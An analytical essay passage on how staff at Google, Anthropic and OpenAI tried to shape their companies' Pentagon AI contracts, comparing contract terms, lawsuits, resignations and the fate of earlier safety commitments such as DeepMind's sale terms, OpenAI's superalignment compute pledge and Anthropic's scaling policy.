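These departures had different causes. Liguori objected at least as much to Google's work for Israel, which she had learned about two years or so before the Pentagon deal, and Mayrhofer had several complaints about management. The named protesters resigned in 2026 after Google had signed, too late to affect that decision. In May 2018, by contrast, Google had not yet decided whether to renew its Project Maven contract. About a dozen employees resigned over that project, according to TechRepublic's *Google's AI pact with Pentagon sparks resignations, highlighting leadership disconnect*. The prospect of more departures could still affect a renewal or a new contract. Liguori told Democracy Now! that petitions weren't enough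 and that staff "should have gone on strike this year", in an interview quoted in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

### Whether Dean could have stopped it

Turner guesses from the lack of binding terms that Dean never threatened to leave. But a threat could have produced such terms only if the Pentagon had been willing to sign them. Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" language for every AI contract, and the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits. Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework. If it would have refused binding terms from any company, a successful threat would have led to no deal, and a failed threat would have led to the deal Google signed. The missing terms therefore can't show whether Dean threatened to leave.

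The fact that Google signed at all is better evidence. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50% chance that Dean threatened to leave. The observer also assumes that Google would certainly have signed without a threat, and that a threat had a 50% chance of making it reject the deal. After the signing, the observer should put the chance that Dean made a threat at one third. If a threat had a 90% chance of working, that figure falls to about 9%. These invented numbers illustrate how Turner's conclusion depends on how much power he thinks Dean had.

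Dean was valuable to Google. In August, Pichai held several meetings to try to keep him, according to a news report that Turner quotes. But refusing the Pentagon could also have seriously harmed Google. In a memo to senior colleagues that spring, Turner predicted that Google would give in, partly because it had many government contracts and was vulnerable in monopoly cases. If Turner was right, Pichai might have signed even expecting to lose Dean. Turner thinks Dean's departure could have left the Gemini project "in shambles", which might have outweighed the government's pressure. Nobody outside Google knows how Pichai weighed these two risks.

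Dean's behaviour after April also supports Turner's guess, though not conclusively. He stayed for about three months after Google signed, then gave a different reason for leaving. So he probably never threatened to resign over the deal, or he did and didn't promptly follow through. He may still have argued hard against the deal. He may even have helped to get the "should not" sentence included, since it covers the two subjects that worried the petitioners, although Google says its terms are standard in the industry.

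### Who opposed the deal from inside

Turner treats the deal as a test of whether Hassabis's senior position gives him influence. But in a reply to a reader of his essay, Turner said his impression was that Hassabis had favoured the deal and had convinced himself it was right, though Turner offered no proof. If Turner is right, Hassabis wasn't trying to stop the deal, so the case can't show whether a determined opponent in his position would have failed. It would instead support the worry that people may no longer want to defend a limit by the time they are senior enough to do it. Hassabis says he changed his mind because the world became more dangerous. Critics could blame his years at Google, and the public record fits both explanations.

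The case is a clearer test for staff who opposed the deal but had no authority to stop it. Turner was one of hundreds of research scientists, yet he had lunch with Google's chief scientist and got an answer from the head of DeepMind. Few companies of Google's size give a research scientist that kind of access. But neither man had to act on what Turner told him, and the policy staff could ignore the framework without giving a reason. The union's demands address this weakness. An independent ethics body could require a reply, and a right to refuse work would let objectors decline to take part even after losing the argument. But Google could grant both demands and still sign the same deal unless the ethics body could also block contracts.

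Google's insiders might have had a better chance of winning contract limits in 2025. The Pentagon had accepted limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance in its existing contract with Anthropic. Staff could have cited that contract to press for similar terms when Google signed its first $200 million agreement, and there was not yet a standing order against such terms. Hegseth issued that order a month before Turner first wrote to Dean.

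## The same demand at Anthropic and OpenAI

The contract limits that Google's staff could have cited in 2025 predated the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but allowed other sensitive work, including offensive cyber operations. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government on a largely undisputed record.

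The order also describes how little Anthropic could do to enforce the policy. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon was already running. Biddle reports that when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. The two limits were formally binding because the Pentagon couldn't drop them on its own, but Anthropic would have struggled to detect a breach.

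### Anthropic's refusal

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its staff AI portal and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two red lines. From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

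In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He thought that AI-driven mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that the law had not caught up with it. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models weren't reliable enough, and he said such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Better models could therefore remove much of his objection to the weapons, but they would make the surveillance worse.

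The Pentagon's spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans and called it illegal, according to DW. This didn't answer Amodei, who had given an example of a practice he believed to be legal. The two sides may have meant different things by "surveillance", as Fortune (2026) suggested at the time.

The Pentagon also had a practical objection. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. A commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier to decide, though Anthropic may have meant to be flexible. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a pro-Trump think tank, argues that armed forces face operational uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

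Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic told Fortune that the Pentagon's latest draft contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The draft isn't public, but that description would also fit the sentence Google accepted in April.

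Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the armed forces. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei what appeared to be revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

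### The lawsuits and the cost

Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. It has won in one and lost in the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic provisionally in March and on the merits on 27 August. The statute in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a military system, and she found that Anthropic did not meet the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties.

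In the other case, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while litigation continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had done this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that the law didn't require a bad motive. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon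 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

The majority's reasoning could affect every lab that sells to the Pentagon. Anthropic's red lines were contract terms, which a customer can ignore if nobody is watching. A stronger safeguard is to train the model to refuse, but the ruling suggests the Pentagon may treat that as a supply-chain risk. Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to their being designated a risk, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic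 Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

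The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but other agencies can still buy it. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished arranging to replace Claude in its classified work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government "only had to win once" to create legal risk for contractors that rely on Anthropic.

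Anthropic lost a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. It estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business, a figure that Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* attributes to reports by Al Jazeera and Reuters. The company has still done well. Its chatbot overtook ChatGPT in Apple's app store after the refusal, and in November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. Officials also kept discussing how the government could use Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. But Amodei couldn't have counted on any of this in February, and a company with less sought-after products might not have recovered.

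### Whether insiders deserve the credit

Anthropic's refusal gives weak support to the argument that safety-minded staff should stay to make a lab hold its red lines, because Amodei didn't need persuading. He negotiated with the Pentagon himself, and in January he had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on AI abuses within democracies. Anthropic said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". There is no public evidence that staff had to press him to refuse, or that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power to elect directors, required him to.

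Anthropic's history may be better evidence for leaving. Amodei and other researchers founded the company in 2021 after quitting OpenAI, which they thought was rushing to build a commercial product without prioritising safety, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. Five years later, they ran a company that could refuse the Pentagon. But a critic of the industry would dislike that their departure also added another competitor to the race to build more capable models, and that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks.

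Staff may still have influenced the refusal without saying anything. In summer 2025, Meta tried to recruit researchers from rival labs with pay packages sometimes worth hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Amodei, Anthropic lost only two employees to Meta and OpenAI lost several dozen. He had declined to change Anthropic's pay to compete and told staff, "you're here for the mission". If people stay mainly for the mission, managers have to expect some of them to leave when the company abandons it. The threat to leave in the earlier bargaining model could then have worked at Anthropic without anyone voicing it.

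Outsiders can't separate this pressure from the founders' own convictions, because both favoured refusal. A better test would be a decision on which Anthropic's leaders and its safety staff disagreed. On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, the company released a new version of its safety framework that dropped its commitment not to train more capable models without proven safeguards. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called that commitment a core safety pledge. According to Mint, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma had announced his departure earlier that month, partly because of a change to a long-held safety policy. If this was the same change, his objection didn't stop it. Anthropic's leaders defended the limits they still believed in and dropped one they had come to see as a mistake, which suggests that their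 views mattered most.

### OpenAI's contract

As Anthropic's deadline approached on 27 February, Sam Altman said he shared Amodei's red lines. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, claimed the deal had more guardrails than any previous agreement of its kind, including Anthropic's. Its three red lines ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

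The contract language it quoted was weaker than this list. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". It said the system would not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause requires human control only where one of these already does. The original text prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and tied even this prohibition to existing legal authorities.

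OpenAI relied more on how it would supply the model. It would run the model in the cloud instead of installing it on devices in the field, keep control of the filters and other safeguards, and have security-cleared staff work with the government. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI can detect and block some misuse, which Anthropic couldn't do. OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. Keeping the model in the cloud makes misuse harder, but a weapon with a reliable connection could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre.

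The government has released only part of the contract. According to Biddle, the version dated 27 February has a "System Oversight" section that the government blacked out completely. The papers released so far from Google and xAI contain no such section, but they don't include either company's contract for classified networks. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI won better oversight than its rivals or whether those rivals have similar terms in documents that are still secret.

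Another document described OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely decline a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it was a draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after the company objected. If so, this is the kind of hidden success that defenders of staying describe, and the public knows about it only because the government released the wrong document. But nobody outside OpenAI knows who objected, or whether the company would have accepted the phrase without that person.

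### The staff criticism and the amendment

OpenAI employees publicly criticised the company's Pentagon deal within days. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he didn't think it "was worth it". A colleague told CNN that many staff accepted the need to support the government but felt that OpenAI had rushed such an important contract (Gold, *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*). The Decoder reported that some customers cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and switched to Claude. Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

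On 2 March, three days after the original announcement, he posted additional contract language under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It also recorded the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibited deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources, a practice Amodei had singled out in his refusal. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also promised not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, use the service without a new agreement, but the contract language it quoted doesn't include this promise.

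The added text didn't mention autonomous weapons, so the original clause was still the only published one on that subject. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, as of 3 March, the parties had agreed to the new language but not formally signed it. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson told Biddle that the signed agreement reflected all three of the company's red lines.

Lawyers and commentators disagreed about how much the amendment binds the Pentagon. Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, asked for independent legal advice on it and then reposted analyses from both sides. Some supported OpenAI's claim that it had secured its red lines, while others called the text "weasel language".

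The amendment can be read as binding, partly because it uses "shall not", which is stronger than Google's "should not". The Pentagon has also put its understanding in writing, which would make it harder for it to argue later that commercial data isn't covered. OpenAI says it can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaches it. The company also says the agreement refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so a later government couldn't loosen the contract by loosening the rules. On this reading, the amendment passes the three tests, since OpenAI can enforce it, neither side can change it alone, and a breach could end the deal.

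On the opposing view, the words "consistent with applicable laws" may let the Pentagon carry out any surveillance its lawyers consider legal. The Intercept concludes that the deal ultimately allows any use the government deems legal. The word "intentionally" leaves another gap, because Anthropic had warned that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. OpenAI's claim about fixed rules is also hard to confirm for weapons. The published text gives a date for the directive that requires testing, but the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", and the Pentagon has orders to revise its policy on autonomous weapons.

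The amendment probably has some legal force, because courts usually try to give each clause a purpose, and a ban on surveillance that was already illegal would add very little. But to enforce it, OpenAI would have to discover a breach and choose to act on it. Altman told staff on 3 March that the company couldn't weigh in on which military operations were good or bad. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, thought the new language addressed the gaps in the original but "strongly" believed that the world shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies.

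Staff can claim some credit for the amendment, but OpenAI was also under pressure because it was losing customers to Anthropic, which it had replaced at the Pentagon. The Pentagon had a strong reason to keep OpenAI, having just ordered Anthropic, its only frontier AI supplier on classified networks, to leave. The Pentagon had also given public assurances about surveillance, which made new wording on that subject an easy concession. The objectors are not known to have won any change on weapons.

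### Two departures with different reasons

Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned over the contract about a week after the announcement, despite the new language on surveillance. She called her decision one of "principle, not people". She accepted that AI had a role in national security but wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected partly to how OpenAI had made its decision, which Altman had already admitted was rushed.

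Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, left a few days before her to join Anthropic. In the statement that Mint quotes, he wrote that many of the people he most trusted had moved to Anthropic, praised its talent and values, and said he wanted to return to hands-on research. He didn't mention the Pentagon there. The timing and his reference to values make it plausible that the deal influenced him, but he may have been planning to move anyway.

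Both left after Altman announced the amendment, so their departures can't have caused it, although managers may have feared resignations. Schwarzer's move also shows how one company's refusal can make it easier to leave another. A researcher who objected to OpenAI's contract could go to a rival that had turned down the Pentagon, keep working on frontier AI, and give up much less than someone who left the industry.

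### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. Employees at two of them, OpenAI and Google, tried to take away that advantage. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked company leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reported nearly 50 signers at OpenAI and 175 at Google. Townhall later reported almost 500 employees of the two companies, apparently referring to the same letter.

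If every leading lab had refused, the Pentagon would have had to accept limits or use weaker models, and punishing one company would have gained it little. But each lab could profit by signing while the others held out. The employees couldn't commit their companies to refusing together, and the passage The Decoder quotes contains no threat to resign. Platformer reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to the "all lawful use" standard by the time of the appeal, so the employees may have been asking their leaders to "continue to refuse" terms they had already accepted. OpenAI announced its deal on the day of the deadline, and Google signed two months later.

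### What explains the different outcomes

The table compares the three companies. For Anthropic, it shows the terms from before the dispute, because the company refused the new ones.

| Company | Who decided | What insiders did | What the terms say | Who can enforce the limits | What changed after protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei, with the other founders still at the company | No known campaign for refusal; staff and leaders appear to have agreed | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic, but it couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model | No protest needed; the Pentagon excluded the company |
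| OpenAI | Altman and OpenAI's management | Public criticism, a joint open letter, and at least one resignation over the contract | All lawful purposes; no intentional domestic surveillance; human control of weapons where law or policy requires it | OpenAI, by ending the contract or using its technical safeguards | Stronger language on surveillance; none posted on weapons |
| Google | Google's senior management | A petition to Dean, open letters, and later resignations | Any lawful purpose; the AI "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight | Nobody, as far as is known | No known change |

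The simplest explanation for Anthropic's refusal is that the founders, who had started the company because of their views on safety, were still in charge when the demand came. At Google, even Hassabis worked within a much larger company that he didn't run. But stated beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because Altman claimed the same red lines and still signed. He and Amodei differed over which wording was good enough, or in how much they were willing to lose for better wording.

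Dependence on government business explains the companies' different responses less well. Google's government contracts and monopoly cases gave it good reason to avoid a fight. Anthropic could refuse more easily because its Pentagon agreement was small for a company that could later raise $81.3 billion. However, the Pentagon also threatened Anthropic's sales to military contractors, and Hegseth initially claimed the power to cut off all of those sales. On commercial grounds alone, signing could easily have been the better choice for Anthropic.

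Staff who care about an issue may have more influence when they make up a larger share of the workforce. The signers of Google's April letter were a tiny fraction of its workforce, whereas OpenAI was much smaller and its staff had already overturned a board decision. The number of signatures doesn't predict the results. OpenAI amended its contract after nearly 50 employees signed the joint letter, while Google signed a deal containing a weaker sentence despite more than 600 signatures. The signers' positions and readiness to leave may have mattered more.

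Public scrutiny probably explains much of OpenAI's amendment. The company published its main contract language, so lawyers and customers could point to specific gaps. People who disliked the deal could also switch to Claude the same day. Google's critics had no published terms to examine, and search engine users can't protest a single military contract as easily as chatbot subscribers, who can cancel.

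All these explanations are harder to test because each company's decision changed the next company's options. Anthropic's refusal gave the Pentagon a reason to accommodate OpenAI. OpenAI's deal then gave the Pentagon a replacement for Claude, and by the time Google signed, its managers had seen what happened to a company that refused. These three linked cases can't show how much influence staff would have had at a founder-led company that depended on the Pentagon, or at a large company with no government business. They also can't show what Anthropic would have done with less committed staff.

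Seeing more of the contracts could explain why Google ended up with "should not" rather than "shall not" on domestic surveillance in April. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If the Pentagon agreed, Google could have had "shall not" and got the weaker wording because its managers didn't insist. If the Pentagon had withdrawn those terms by then, insisting might not have helped. Google's drafts would show which of these happened, and whether anyone inside the company asked for the stronger word.

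## Whether commitments won from inside last

In 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained terms of sale that ruled out all military use of the lab's technology. This was a broader limit than the one Turner asked for in 2026, which would have allowed missile defence and logistics. By the time Google signed with the Pentagon, the 2014 restriction had lapsed, and the company had deleted a second one that it published in 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic have also dropped safety promises that their own staff obtained or wrote. All four promises are old enough for outsiders to see what happened when they became hard to keep.

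### DeepMind's terms of sale

The sale agreement isn't public, and accounts of the restriction differ. Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". TIME reported in 2024 that the promise covered military or surveillance purposes. The introduction to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, a 2025 interview, says it covered military or weapons purposes. Using DeepMind's technology to sort intercepted phone calls for a civilian spy agency would breach the first version but perhaps not the last.

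It is also unclear who could have enforced the promise. Google made it to people who then became its employees, and after the sale Google owned the company that would have had to enforce it. The founders might have been able to sue as former owners, but no public report suggests they threatened to.

According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, DeepMind negotiated a second protection in the year before the sale, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that senior London barristers drew up. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a person can. If DeepMind ever built one, an ethics board would control the core technology, and Google could not take it over alone. One anonymous source told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another said all three founders sat on the board.

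As described, the agreement was binding in the sense used here. But it covered a technology that didn't exist yet, and apparently left Google free to sell whatever DeepMind built in the meantime.

The board was also secret. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google several times who sat on it and whether it had met. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the company had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well", and that its discussions were confidential because it was internal. Kirsch has since written that the board held one informal meeting in 2015 and that the company then effectively abandoned it. If he is right, employees who were reassured by the board in 2016 had no way to learn that it had stopped working.

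DeepMind's health division made some weaker promises. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who led it, wrote in 2016 that the company would never link patient data to Google's accounts, products or services. He also set up a panel of independent reviewers. One of them, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight, according to people who spoke to Hodson. They said Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director, but DeepMind said it didn't recall this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, thought its members had an unusual advantage because they had no duty of confidentiality to the company and could speak openly.

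In November 2018, Google announced that it would absorb the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Neither Suleyman's statement nor the panel prevented this. But DeepMind told Hodson that no hospital contract had yet moved to Google and none would without the hospital's consent. The hospitals could refuse because they had signed contracts, but the panel could only object in public.

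DeepMind's managers then sought protection for the whole company. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profits use. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal story reporting that Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021. Instead, DeepMind's work would be reviewed by an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives, whereas the board in the 2014 design was meant to restrain Google.

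Hassabis's bargaining position had weakened by then. Hodson, writing five years after the sale, thought Hassabis had power over Google because researchers were loyal to him, DeepMind brought the company good publicity, and Alphabet's chief executive, Larry Page, sympathised with him. Page gave up that job in December 2019. DeepMind, which lost £282 million in 2017, also depended on Google for money and for computing power that only a few companies could supply. If Hassabis had left with his best researchers, he would have had to ask another large company for both.

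In 2024, DeepMind employees circulated a letter asking its leaders to end military access to DeepMind's technology and create a body to prevent it in future. Three months later, four people with knowledge of the matter told TIME that Google had done neither. Google said the work in question wasn't directed at classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services. At the time of the 2025 interview, TIME wrote that the pledge "is no more", because Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli armed forces. Nobody has published a document cancelling the restriction, so outsiders can't tell whether Google and the founders agreed to end it or Google stopped applying it.

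### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after the staff protest over Project Maven. They listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose or use was to injure people or directly help to injure them, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", as Turner quotes it. Google also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm and technology whose purpose went against international law and human rights.

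Google could change the principles on its own, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote at the time that the company was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. The principles still seem to have had some effect. Google cited them when it dropped out of the competition for the JEDI contract that October, although it also lacked some of the required certifications, so it may have given up less than the contract's size suggests.

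The 2018 weapons clause didn't clearly cover general-purpose models. Such a model on a classified network isn't a weapon, and its main purpose isn't to injure anyone. Google could therefore have argued that the Pentagon deal of April 2026 complied with the clause, unless it learned that an officer was using Gemini to choose targets. It might never have learned this, since it probably can't see how the Pentagon uses the model.

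Google removed its prohibitions on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. Hassabis announced the change in a post with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead. In an interview afterwards, Hassabis claimed that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner thinks this claim can't be reconciled with the announcement, and pointed out the discrepancy to colleagues at the time.

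In 2025 Google dropped the part of its 2018 list that employees had fought for, which ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The 2018 list already allowed Google to go ahead with other risky technologies if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the harm, and Hassabis defended the new version with the same test. On a charitable reading, Google judged projects the same way before and after. But the 2018 list had kept weapons and those kinds of surveillance outside the test so that nobody could argue for them case by case, and the 2025 version made them subject to it.

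Many of Turner's colleagues expressed disappointment on an internal channel, but there is no sign that management reconsidered. A Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million followed five months later, and the classified deal almost fifteen months later. Staff who opposed military work therefore had more than a year's warning before the classified deal.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's alignment research, would lead it. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over four years. Compute means computing power, which AI researchers need for nearly every experiment.

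OpenAI promised less than many readers assumed. Its pledge covered a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and none of what it bought later. As an invented example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, it would use 1,500 units over four years. The team's 20 units would be about 1.3% of that, even if OpenAI kept its promise in full. The share would shrink at any fast-growing company that made the same promise.

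In May 2024, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received close to the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. The announcement gave no schedule, so staff couldn't point to a date by which OpenAI had broken its promise, and management could have replied that most of the four years remained.

Sutskever and Leike announced in the middle of that month that they were leaving OpenAI. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Within days, about ten months into the four years, the company broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic to do similar work.

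Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing power the team received or why it fell short. One likely reason for the shortfall is that researchers, product teams and safety staff were competing for scarce chips, and the product teams could point to waiting customers. The team's standing may also have suffered after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to dismiss Altman and then lost his board seat.

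Leike had more authority than most insiders. He led the team and could cite a public promise, but he didn't control the computing power. A researcher negotiating a similar promise would do better to ask for a monthly compute allocation that the team can see and only the board can reduce. A smaller share on those terms might be worth more than 20% on OpenAI's terms.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

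Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, and 80,000 Hours credits it with prompting similar safety frameworks elsewhere. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set safeguards for each level. If the company became able to build more dangerous models before it had the matching safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could not veto the change.

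Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always let the company loosen its requirements in some circumstances. The first version allowed this in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being close to causing a catastrophe. A 2024 revision added that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. The policy also affected how Anthropic released its models. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protection against theft and against misuse for chemical or biological weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the capability level that required it.

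Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it may miss, and regular reports on the risks its models pose. It would consider delaying development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic judges both conditions itself, and it may never have a significant lead because several rivals are close behind.

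Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it at greater length on LessWrong in his own name. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He conceded that people had nonetheless come to think Anthropic had bound itself to stop, and that the company was responsible for this. He also thought some of the old requirements distorted safety work, because staff had to satisfy a rule written in advance even when other work would have reduced the risk more.

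Anthropic also said that, at the highest levels of its old policy, a single company may be unable to protect a model from the world's best-funded spies without a government's help. If so, the policy would have required Anthropic to stop because of a problem it couldn't fix alone, while less careful companies overtook it.

The Pentagon's demand probably didn't cause the change, since Karnofsky says he had been pushing for it for about a year. Some people suspected a connection because the new version appeared on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum.

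Critics reply that Anthropic removed the pledge just as it was starting to matter. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME the change suggested that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with what the models could do. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm. A promise to stop if safeguards fall behind matters only once they have, which is also when a company has the most to lose by stopping.

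Karnofsky's strongest argument for the rewrite is about honesty. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, the old text misled people who joined or praised the company because of it, and Anthropic was right to correct it. But some of those people had already relied on the text for more than two years. If Anthropic might have paused alone, the rewrite gave up a protection that no other frontier lab has replaced.

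Karnofsky, who is about as committed to AI safety as any senior person in the industry, used his influence to remove a limit he thought was a mistake. He had already said that he would not decide whether to halt based on any fixed level of capability. His case complicates the usual picture, in which insiders ask for limits and managers resist. An employee who trusts safety-minded colleagues to defend a written commitment should find out whether they still believe in it.

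### Sixteen companies and the White House

Four well-known cases can't show how often AI companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure this for a larger group. In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to accept eight commitments, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Apple joined in 2024. Because the government obtained these promises, they are better evidence of how companies treat voluntary commitments in general than of what insiders can win.

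Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. One is whether the company advances AI safety research. For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, they searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and gave a point if they found enough evidence.

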